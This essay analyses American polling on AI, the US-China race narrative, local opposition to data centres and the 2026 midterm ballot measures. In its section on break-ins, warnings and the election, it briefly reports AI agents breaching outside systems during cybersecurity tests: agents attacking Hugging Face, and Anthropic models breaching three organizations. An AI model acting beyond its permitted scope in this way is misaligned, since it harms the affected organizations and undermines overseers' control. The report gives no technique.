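When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how expert-level and superhuman AI develop, international scientific organizations were among the most popular answers, along with national regulators and independent scientists. Technology companies came fourth. But wanting scientists to have influence is very different from supporting a treaty with Beijing.

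### Distrust of Chinese compliance

In the same undated poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% trusted it a great deal. Distrust could be lower now, since Pew has found less hostility to China in recent years, and naming the Communist Party rather than China may have encouraged distrust. But even if the figure were much lower, many Americans would still be doubtful.

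Distrust doesn't necessarily make people oppose an agreement, since countries have often signed arms control treaties with rivals they didn't trust. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted shortly before the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. The Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, commissioned the poll with ReThink Media. It found that 91% wanted to negotiate a new agreement that would keep or tighten the limits. Probably few of these voters trusted the Russian government. But each side has decades of experience counting nuclear weapons, and there is no comparable experience with AI.

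A University of Maryland survey tested the objection about cheating on one form of AI, lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. Researchers gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty to ban them. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that restraint could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. After considering both sides, 74% wanted the United States to work for a ban and an international agency to enforce it, with no significant difference between the parties. Supporters of an AI slowdown can take some encouragement from this, because most people took the objection seriously and still wanted the treaty. But few people like the idea of "killer robots", and banning them would disrupt people's lives much less than slowing a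 technology they use at work.

Some Americans' support for AI-enabled autonomous weapons depends on what other countries do. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports two versions of a Gallup question about developing these weapons. When the question didn't mention other countries, 39% supported developing them and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. About one person in six would therefore drop their opposition if other nations went first.

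Such people would matter a great deal to an agreement on AI. Under Public First's wording, which is the least favourable to caution, 35% favoured developing AI responsibly even if China took the lead. Since they were willing to slow down alone, they would have no obvious reason to abandon an agreement if China cheated. A majority would require support from another 16% of respondents, drawn from those who chose the frontier option or were unsure. Many of them would probably support the agreement only while they believed China was complying, and a credible report of a secret Chinese project could turn them against it.

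This makes verification important politically as well as technically. Trump and Xi's understanding on human control of military AI did not appear in any written statement, so voters who distrusted Beijing had nothing to check its conduct against. An agreement with inspections would give them more reason to support a slowdown, but they would also be more likely to find out if China broke the agreement.

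## Whether leaders' messages change American opinion on the race

Experiments give little support to the idea that leaders persuaded Americans to want an AI race. In the most direct test, a message urging the United States to stay ahead of China barely changed people's answers. Better evidence that leaders influence opinion is that Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on AI since late 2024, but that shift could have other causes.

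### An experiment from before ChatGPT

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for a research centre on AI governance at the University of Oxford. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) used the survey to test three messages about a US-China arms race. They registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

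Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the two countries were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. Chance then decided what each person read next:

- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalist message described military and technology leaders who wanted the government to invest much more in AI, and to work with American companies, so as to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
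- The war-risk message warned that both countries might deploy military AI they could not understand or control, and that a rapid, automated escalation could involve nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization and that, with proper management, it could also do good.

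People then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Message | People | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
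|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist message did not measurably raise support for military investment. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), average support was about 0.09 points lower in the group given the message than in the control group, with a margin of error of roughly 0.15 points either way. These averages leave out people who answered "don't know". The message could have had a tiny positive effect, but a large one is very unlikely.

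Only the war-risk message had a significant effect. It lowered the average score for military investment by 0.19, from about 0.62 to 0.43, with a margin of error of roughly 0.16. That margin is a rough calculation from the published answers, and the true one is probably a little wider because YouGov weighted its sample. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the report's chapter on the experiment, calls this a 27% decrease. The 27% is presumably a relative fall in the average score. It can't be percentage points, because agreement fell by only three.

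Even this effect may have been luck. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, so even if no message worked, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison would look significant. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents but had no effect on support for investment. Musk's talk of world war may have been more alarming than Hawking's mixture of fear and hope, but the experiment wasn't designed to compare them.

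### What the experiment tested

The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe measured only the added effect of reading an argument about it. If the opening paragraph made everyone more willing to spend money on military AI, comparing the groups would not show it. To measure the effect of the race narrative itself, researchers would need a group that read nothing about China.

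The experiment also didn't test party cues. The messages quoted a security official, an entrepreneur and a physicist, and didn't identify any as a Democrat or a Republican. A voter who ignored an anonymous official might still have listened to Trump.

Zhang and Dafoe think the messages had so little effect partly because people didn't see the two policies as alternatives. The correlation between answers to the two statements was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with matching opposition to the other. It was −0.12 among people who had read the war-risk message. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone who wants to communicate the dangers of an arms race has to explain the trade-offs, and suggest testing opinion articles or videos explaining that investing in military AI makes cooperation with China less likely.

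That is plausible, but none of the three messages explained this trade-off, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining it would work. Both statements mentioned a downside, and about half the sample agreed with each of them anyway. Wanting both policies isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The United States, for example, built nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War while negotiating limits on them.

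The results are most useful as a baseline from a time when few people had thought about AI. In a separate part of the survey, half the sample rated American AI research and the other half rated China's. About a quarter had no opinion, but 53% rated China's research above average or best in the world, compared with 46% for America's. Americans were therefore already slightly more inclined to rate China's research highly before the most intense talk of a race. The chapter suggests that news stories about China catching up may have given them this impression.

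In the 2023 experiment on bipartisanship, warnings about China made supporters of both parties more assertive. The effects may have been easier to see than in 2018 because the control group had read nothing about China. But the policy questions weren't about AI, and there still seems to be little experimental work on whether warnings about China make people less willing to regulate AI.

### When elite cues work

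Guisinger and Saunders wanted to know why leaders and experts moved opinion on foreign policy in some experiments but not in others. In 2012 they ran nine experiments of the same design on a sample of about 2,000 people. Two were about China, one on its currency and one on the American military's "pivot" towards it. The other topics included Iran, Syria, climate change and international courts. A control group read a short description of each issue. The other participants also read a view that many experts held, which the researchers attributed to Democratic experts, Republican experts or experts with no stated party.

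Which experts could change people's minds depended on how many people didn't already share the experts' view and how far apart the parties were. When many people didn't share it and the parties were close together, any expert could persuade them, even one from the other party. When the parties were already far apart, experts without a party label had little effect, and partisan experts mostly moved their own side, which widened the gap. When nearly everyone already agreed with the experts, no message could change opinion much.

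By these conditions, leaders have little left to gain by telling Americans that their country should lead in AI. About three-quarters of Americans already see some value in a lead, and 72% of RAND's respondents rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Leaders of both parties also endorse that goal.

Opinion could change much more on whether to put speed before caution. Most people choose caution, and equal shares of Democrats and Republicans did so in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll. Guisinger and Saunders's results suggest that a good argument for speed could have persuaded people in both parties at the time, whoever made it. But their participants heard only one view on each issue, while anyone who follows AI hears prominent people arguing for both speed and caution.

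If party leaders take opposite sides, voters may start to listen only to their own party's leaders. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans about AI and found that concern was bipartisan and that the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do". It said a party could benefit from convincing voters that it had the right approach. If that is right, leaders can still shape opinion on AI, but when one party tries, the other party's voters may stop listening on this issue too.

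Researchers can test an argument separately from the person who makes it. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which voters read quotations about AI from prominent people, in random order and without their names, which measures how convincing the words are. If a second, randomly chosen group saw the same quotations with the names attached, any difference between the groups would be the effect of naming the speaker.

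### The China question asked twice

America's New Majority Project asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat from China. Support for rapid development rose by 14 points and support for limits fell by 16. The share who chose neither hardly changed, so most of the movement was from limits to rapid development. The shift is much bigger than any in the 2018 experiment, but the evidence for it is weaker.

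Everyone in this poll considered the threat from China, so there was no comparison group. Being asked twice may have led some people to change their answer, but others may have kept their first answer to look consistent, in which case the true effect was larger. The pollsters also asked whether people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement on AI. If that question came before people were asked the second time, it might have caused part of the shift, since limits look less attractive to someone who has just thought about China cheating.

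Random assignment would have avoided most of these problems. The pollsters could have asked half the sample about China and then about AI policy, and the other half about AI policy straight away, so that each person stated a preference once.

Republicans and Democrats barely differed in their first answers to this undated poll. Before considering China, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred limits on rapid AI development.

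### How the parties moved apart

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, Democrats supported AI development more than Republicans did, even after the researchers accounted for age, education, income and other characteristics. Since April 2024, the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones has asked 11 Americans a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" (*Support for AI Development*, 2024). From December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

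Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. The 2018 result conflicts with the simplest version of this idea, because Republicans controlled the White House and Congress then too. But AI was obscure in 2018, and Republican voters had little reason to connect it with Trump. By 2025, he had made American dominance in AI an official goal.

Trump's support for AI didn't win over the public as a whole. In Jones's survey, average support among all respondents rose until about April 2025 and then fell, and by May 2026 it was about half its starting level. His respondents take paid online surveys, and only about one in twenty was 65 or over, so their level of support may not match the whole country's. The trends are more reliable because he has asked the same question and recruited people the same way throughout.

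The question doesn't mention China, but other polls show a party gap on the race itself. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. Fear of being behind doesn't explain this gap, because Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% against 30%). Most people in both parties still saw some value in leading.

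Politico's September 2026 poll found a similar divide. According to Goddard, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but many, especially Trump's voters, also gave high priority to staying ahead of other countries, including China. Swartz reports a similar difference in Change Research's April 2026 survey, where Republicans were more opposed to AI regulation than Democrats or independents.

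In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. This was a chance to see whether his supporters would follow him, but Politico published its poll on 16 September, too early to show much of a response. A good comparison would require asking the same question before and after his statements. Jones's daily survey could do this, but his published analysis ends in May. The survey also samples 11 people a day, so detecting a modest change within one party would take months.

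### Three explanations of the gap

Republicans may have become more favourable to AI because Trump is. The timing of the reversal in Jones's survey fits this explanation. So does the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012), which used repeated interviews with the same people and found that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt his policies. However, Republicans moved ahead in December 2024, before Trump returned to office or announced an AI plan. They may have been responding to his election rather than to anything he said about AI.

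Older values could also produce a gap without any new message. Republicans tend to be more hostile to China and more sceptical of regulation, so they would probably be more likely to want a lead in AI whoever was president. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) offers some support, though its respondents were officials rather than ordinary voters. In its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when Biden was president, Republican officials were already less supportive of regulating AI than Democratic ones.

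General ideology doesn't seem to divide people on AI everywhere. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed more than 14,000 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 in the United States. Political ideology had no clear effect on support for regulation, though this result combines all seven countries and could hide an American divide. But values that have hardly changed can't easily explain why Democrats supported AI development more than Republicans did in 2018, while Republicans support it more now. Those values better explain the partisan gap on leading China, where Republicans' views of AI and of China lead to the same position.

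The gap might also have opened because people changed parties. Suppose each party has 100 supporters, and 50 in each favour AI development. If ten Democrats who favour it become Republicans, and ten Republicans who oppose it become Democrats, support rises to 60% among Republicans and falls to 40% among Democrats, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Few people are likely to choose a party because of AI, but men in Jones's survey were more supportive of AI than women, so if many men became Republicans for other reasons, support for AI among Republicans would rise. Jones recruits new people each day, so he can't tell whether Republicans changed their minds or whether different people began to call themselves Republicans.

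Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help separate these explanations. If people were Republicans before they supported AI, and their support rose after Trump promoted it, they probably followed him. If they had supported it all along, their values or their choice of party would be more likely explanations.

Chip exports would be an especially good test, because Trump has acted against what many Republicans wanted. TIME reported that in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 63% of voters, including 73% of Republicans, thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Trump has since approved sales of advanced chips to China. The poll question was about models, not chips, but someone who wants to keep one from China will usually want to keep the other from it too. If Republicans who opposed such exports came to accept them after Trump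 did, hostility to China could hardly explain the change.

### News coverage and opinion of China

Most people hear leaders through the news, so coverage of China could affect opinion even if few voters listen to speeches. Huang, Cook and Xie (2021), in *Large-scale Quantitative Evidence of Media Impact on Public Opinion toward China*, compared 267,907 New York Times articles on China with 101 surveys of American opinion. They trained a language model to classify each article as positive, negative or neutral on eight topics, and combined the surveys into a yearly measure of opinion from 1974 to 2019.

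Two measures of coverage in one year together explained 54% of the variance in opinion the next: the share of culture articles that were positive and the share of democracy articles that were negative.

The fact that the coverage came first doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind. When the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, American newspapers reported it and Americans thought worse of China. The articles told people what had happened, but their tone may have added little to the effect of the news itself. A president who starts a trade war can also make both newspapers and voters more hostile toward China. Surveys often register such changes later than daily newspapers do, so coverage can predict opinion even when both have the same cause.

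Public opinion may also influence news coverage. Huang and colleagues note that news organizations respond to what their audiences want, so editors may publish more critical articles because readers have become more critical of China. Opinion also changes slowly, so last year's coverage may partly reflect what the public already thought then. It would help to know whether coverage still predicted opinion after accounting for the previous year's opinion, and whether opinion predicted later coverage equally well.

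The 54% may also be too high. The researchers chose the topics and time lags that fitted best, and they had fewer than fifty years of data, so some of the fit could be chance. They tried to limit this by using only two predictors, and they describe their analysis as "neither conclusive nor causal". A better test would be whether the same formula predicts opinion after 2019, which it was not built to fit.

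The study has little bearing on the AI race because none of its eight topics was technology or military rivalry. The best single predictor of opinion was coverage of Chinese culture. If the relationship is causal, the newspaper's admiring articles about Chinese art and food may have shaped Americans' views of China more than its coverage of competition between the two countries did.

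## How AI moved from expert debate to mass concern in the United States

Americans told pollsters they wanted AI to slow down long before they treated it as an important issue. In a 2023 survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, Vox reported. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought the results showed "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". But politicians could ignore this as long as voters cared more about other issues, as voters almost certainly did. Even in December 2025, only 7% of Americans named AI when asked to pick five issues for the president and Congress to focus on.

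Navigator Research, a project that advises progressives, conducted that poll and has repeated the question since. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the share naming AI rising to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

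Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose only from 60% to 66%. Most of the people who began to call AI a priority had probably already wanted regulation, and it now mattered more to them. But opinions of AI itself got worse. In December, people with a favourable view outnumbered those with an unfavourable one by eight points (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). By September, they were nine points behind.

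### Data centres came before the break-ins

Many Americans were already fighting data centres in spring 2026. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions by about two to one in a referendum that was the first of its kind, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). By May, a tracking website listed at least 268 local opposition groups in 37 states (*Turns out, nobody wants a data center in their backyard*, Mother Jones, 2026). When Gallup first asked about data centres that spring, seven in ten people opposed having one nearby, including 48% who were strongly opposed (*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones, 2026).

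In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). The developer had already withdrawn, and Governing notes that nobody ran a formal campaign against the ban, so the margin may overstate local opposition.

In Navigator's surveys, the share of Americans who opposed a data centre in their community rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026. The share who were strongly opposed more than doubled, from 17% to 36%. Gallup found a higher level of opposition in May, but the two organizations asked different questions, so the difference doesn't mean that opposition fell over the summer.

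Yet the share who called AI a national priority rose by only four points between December and August. Town councils and state utility regulators handle data centres, so someone could fight hard against one without wanting Congress to focus on AI. Navigator asked only about the president and Congress, so it may have missed much of the early concern.

### Break-ins, warnings and an election

Attention rose much faster after August, by ten points in two months, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed an attack in mid-July, and OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity test. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations in badly configured tests. In late August, the research group METR reported that about 700 agents had joined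 the attack on Hugging Face.

Warnings from inside the industry came next. An Anthropic researcher resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Amodei called for developers to slow down, and Altman said he agreed. Navigator's September figure appeared just five days later, so their statements can hardly explain it, but they could have contributed to October's.

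Opposition to data centres was widespread months before the incidents, so the incidents could not have started it. They may have turned a local complaint into a national concern. However, the first disclosures came in July, and in August only 11% named AI as a priority, so any such effect built up slowly or depended on the later coverage.

The election explains the autumn rise as well as incidents and warnings do. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), and campaigns advertise most in the last weeks before a vote. Polls from after the election could help separate the two explanations. Attention to AI should now fall if advertising raised it, but if incidents and warnings did, it should hold up and rise again when the next ones come.

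Warnings alone had not made AI a mass concern before. In May 2023 Altman and Amodei signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet two and a half years later 93% of Americans left AI out of their top five issues. The 2026 warnings may have been more persuasive because people had just read about AI agents doing something they were not supposed to do.

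### Experience and messages

Few of these causes reached most Americans directly. Some residents can hear a data centre's cooling fans, and families notice when their electricity bills go up. But those families need a utility company, a neighbour, a reporter or a candidate to tell them that data centres are responsible for the increase, and they may hear that explanation whether or not it is true in their area.

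Most people who oppose data centres probably don't live near one. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported earlier in 2026 that few Americans claimed to know a lot about them. Views of AI also differ little by region. Boudreau says Midwesterners and Southerners, who live where most of the construction is, have the most unfavourable views, but the share of Southerners with an unfavourable view, 51%, is the same as the national share, and the Midwestern share is only four points higher.

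Exit polls show a similar pattern. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation of AI, reports that 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, compared with 56% of voters nationally. Ohio had more local votes on data centres than any other state and a Senate race in which they were a central issue, so its figure should have been higher than the national one if local experience or advertising caused most of the concern. Ohio also has a larger share of Republicans than the country does, and Republicans give AI less weight, which could hide a local effect. Even so, national news and conversation seem to have mattered at least as much as living near a data centre.

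Fear for jobs is harder to date, because Navigator's published series doesn't track it. Most of this fear is about the future. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* quotes a Minnesota truck driver who still has his job but imagines self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate near his home. Young union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, that they worried about careers they were just beginning. These fears rest partly on other people's predictions, and some of the most alarming have come from AI executives. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks those warnings reinforced public anxiety.

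Most Americans (55%) use AI at least once a week, but frequent users are less anxious about it than people who rarely or never use it. In Navigator's October survey, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% were more anxious. Among people who used it rarely or never, 11% were more hopeful and 58% were more anxious. Some people may avoid AI because they already dislike it. Either way, the most anxious people have the least experience with AI, so they must have learned to worry about it in some other way.

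The incidents fall between experience and elite messages. They were real events, but almost nobody outside the affected organizations noticed them until OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and journalists described them. The warnings from Amodei and others were plainly elite messages, though against racing. If those warnings worked, elites did shape American opinion on AI in 2026, but in the opposite direction from the one critics of the race narrative have in mind.

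### Why people oppose data centres

When Gallup asked opponents of AI data centers for their reasons, half mentioned resources such as water, land and the power grid. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports that 22% gave quality-of-life reasons, including traffic and property values, and 16% mentioned noise or other pollution. One in five cited higher costs, according to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*. Only 14% said they disliked or distrusted AI, and 12% said it could replace workers, so at most about a quarter of opponents gave a reason about AI itself rather than the data centers.

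Navigator's September survey found similar concerns. The most common were that data centres would use too much energy and raise bills (44%) and would use up scarce water (38%). A smaller share (24%) worried that officials were approving data centres in secret or without giving residents a say.

People's views of AI are closely related to their views of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. When he explained that data centres also support Netflix and GPS, some participants replied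 that those services already worked fine, so they didn't see why anyone needed more buildings.

Both findings could be true if people weigh the costs of a data centre against the benefits they expect from AI. Someone who uses AI every day and expects it to cure diseases may put up with some noise, while someone who expects it to take her job has no reason to, though she may still mention the water if a pollster asks why she objects. People who fight a local project could also come to dislike AI as a result. An experiment could test how much AI matters by describing the same building, with the same use of water and power, as an AI data centre to half of a sample and as a factory to the other half. If both halves opposed it about equally, they would mostly be objecting to large buildings.

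### Counting the ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limiting development in 40 of them. The count comes from Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks American elections, and this table is based on the breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
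|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | All approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | All approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Both approved |
| Non-binding statement in favour | 7 | All defeated |
| Approval of a particular site or deal | 6 | All defeated |
| Extra review of certain developments | 1 | Defeated |

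The industry's side won only the last measure, in Harwood, North Dakota. That measure covered industrial projects in general, so the result doesn't show that Harwood's voters like data centres.

Other counts differ mainly because they cover different periods. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives 46 of 47, including six votes from earlier in the year that all went against data centres. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), written for a lobbying firm, counts at least 50 measures in 13 states, including three that voters will decide in December.

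The lowest figure, 33, dates from election night. News From The States' *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) reported that 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading, with results still to come on about a dozen. The count came from a tracker described in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Redbud includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centres, so its total could differ slightly from Ballotpedia's even after a full count. The two totals are not independent, because Redbud compiled its list partly from Ballotpedia's.

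In March, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed only five measures for the whole year. In September, Ballotpedia counted 38. Citizens' petitions had qualified 31 of them and local governments had put forward the other seven, so none had to wait for Congress or a political party. Local politics is the clearest case so far of bottom-up pressure on AI development, although national campaigns may have encouraged residents.

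A yes vote meant limits on data centres in 28 ballot measures and support for them in 13. Voters approved 27 of the first kind and none of the second, so they seem to have understood the questions rather than simply voting no on everything. Persily sees little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

The 40 of 41 result does not measure national opinion, because petitions succeed where people are already angry, and towns that wanted a data centre had little reason to vote on one. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures, and nine of the 41 were non-binding. National polls suggest that this selection exaggerated the opposition, but that most voters still shared it. In the NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters across the country opposed a new data centre in their community.

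### How 56% and 1% can both be right

In the same exit poll, 23% of voters said AI and data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. A week later Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal had run its own post-election poll, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes.

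Several polls from October help explain the difference. Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). Gallup ran a similar survey (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026), asking 1,057 registered voters about 11 issues, according to UA.News (*Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*). The New York Times and Siena asked for the single most important issue, and the Cato Institute reports the result.

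| Poll | Task | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll, November | Say how much of a factor it was | 56% crucial or major |
| Pew Research Center, October | Rate each of 16 issues | 44% very important, 11th of 16 |
| Gallup, October | Rate each of 11 issues | Between 29% and about 40% extremely important, 10th of 11 |
| Navigator Research, October | Pick five issues for the president and Congress | 21% |
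| New York Times and Siena, October | Name the most important issue | Under 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove your vote, apparently with one answer from a list | 1% |

The range for Gallup follows from AI's place between climate change, which came last with 29%, and immigration, with about 40%.

AI's share falls when poll questions let people choose fewer issues. Pew's 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important. AI, at 44%, was slightly below the average for the list. Since 84% called the economy very important, at least 28% of voters must have said this about both AI and the economy. If a pollster lets those people choose only one issue, most will presumably choose the economy.

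The categories also overlap. A voter angry that a data centre has raised his electricity bill can tell an exit pollster that data centres were a major factor in his vote, then tell Cygnal that he voted on the cost of living. Lori Lodes, the head of the advocacy group Climate Power, said data centres had "really defined affordability for folks". If she is right, single-choice questions understate AI's influence because some of it shows up as concern about prices.

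Buchanan had a reason to play the issue down, because his firm is Republican and his party had just lost an election in which its opponents campaigned against data centres. But the New York Times and Siena got almost the same result before the election. CBS News, like NBC, found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but the two results probably come from the same interviews, because the big television networks have long shared their exit polling.

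Some commentators read too much into the exit poll. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says in its subheading that a majority of voters called data centres "a top issue". Voters had only called them an important factor, and could have said the same of several other issues. CBS News said data centres were not the most important issue, and the Cato Institute notes that AI came last in several of NBC's own exit polls, behind the cost of living and corruption. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll before the election found strong opposition to data centres but more concern about the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

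None of these polls measured how many votes AI changed. People who called AI a crucial or major factor were more likely to vote for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway. In Pew's survey, 54% of people who planned to vote for a Democrat said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who planned to vote for a Republican. To estimate AI's effect, researchers would need to find voters who switched sides and work out whether they would have switched if AI had not been an issue.

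In response to another Pew question, 61% of voters said they disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8% said they liked them. Even among people who planned to vote Republican, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. A candidate who supports a local data centre could therefore lose many more voters than they gain, even if hardly anyone ranks AI as their top issue. Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries Democrats should crack down on.

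### The small part played by China

Americans began to pay attention to AI because of bills, water, jobs, security incidents and warnings about safety. None of these causes was an event in China, which counts against the simplest version of the rivalry view.

China is also missing from the main worries people report. In October, Navigator asked Americans to choose their two biggest concerns about AI. The most common choice, at 44%, was safety and security, which included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Economic harms such as lost jobs and social harms such as fake content followed, at 35% each. Some people who chose safety and security may have been thinking of Chinese hackers, and others of scam calls or AI that nobody can control.

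People can't choose competition with China in a poll that doesn't offer it as an answer, but AP-NORC's autumn poll listed it as a goal and it still came last. Republicans gave it more weight than Democrats did. A Utah science teacher who took part said she didn't understand why Americans couldn't take a more humane approach to AI than saying of China, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it."

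The people who mention China in arguments about AI and data centres are mostly those who want to build them. Microsoft's Brad Smith argued in 2023 against America slowing down, because China might race ahead, and in 2026 Trump rejected a slowdown for a similar reason. After hundreds of people protested against his plan for a huge data centre in Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary said on Fox News that opponents were "proxies for the Chinese government".

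The race argument doesn't seem to have become a common reason for wanting a data centre either. Among the minority in Gallup's survey who would welcome one nearby, two-thirds mentioned local economic benefits, and 55% mentioned jobs. Only 6% said AI was inevitable or the future, and the reasons Engadget lists don't include beating China.

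## Whether American opinion has changed policy on the race

American voters have stopped some data centres, and the 2026 election has made it harder for Congress to override state AI laws. Public opinion has had much less visible effect on policy towards China. That fits older research, which found that officials' views on foreign policy were closer to those of business leaders and experts than to the public's.

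### Whose views officials share

Jacobs and Page (2005), in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, used three decades of surveys to compare the influence of business leaders, experts, labour leaders and the public. They calculated how well each group's opinions predicted those of officials in the House, the Senate and the executive branch, after accounting for the other groups' opinions. Earlier researchers had often studied one group at a time, which can give that group credit for policies that others also wanted.

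Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of business leaders, 40% of the public and 65% of officials favour a policy on one issue. On a second issue, the figures are 30%, 60% and 35%. Officials are close to business leaders both times. If this happened on issue after issue, the calculation would give business leaders a lot of weight and the public very little.

Internationally oriented business leaders had the strongest and most consistent influence, followed by experts. Labour had a smaller effect, and the public had considerably less influence, except under particular conditions. The results were similar for economic, military and diplomatic issues. Some of the calculations used earlier opinions to predict what officials wanted later, which makes it less likely that officials had simply persuaded the business leaders.

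However, Jacobs and Page were explaining what officials said they wanted, not what the government did. Officials and business leaders may also agree because they have similar backgrounds and read the same reports. Jacobs and Page acknowledge that business may influence the experts, so some of the experts' apparent influence may belong to business. A study like this would also mostly miss what V. O. Key called latent opinion, because an official who likes a policy but drops it for fear of voters can still say in a survey that he likes it.

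In *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*, Page and Jacobs found many substantial gaps between the views of officials and the public over 30 years, and no sign that they were narrowing.

### Officials who misread the public

Officials can't follow public opinion if they don't know what it is. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the surveys in which elites overestimated how isolationist Americans are. These elites worked on foreign policy in government, Congress, think tanks, universities and the media, and they estimated what share of the public held each opinion.

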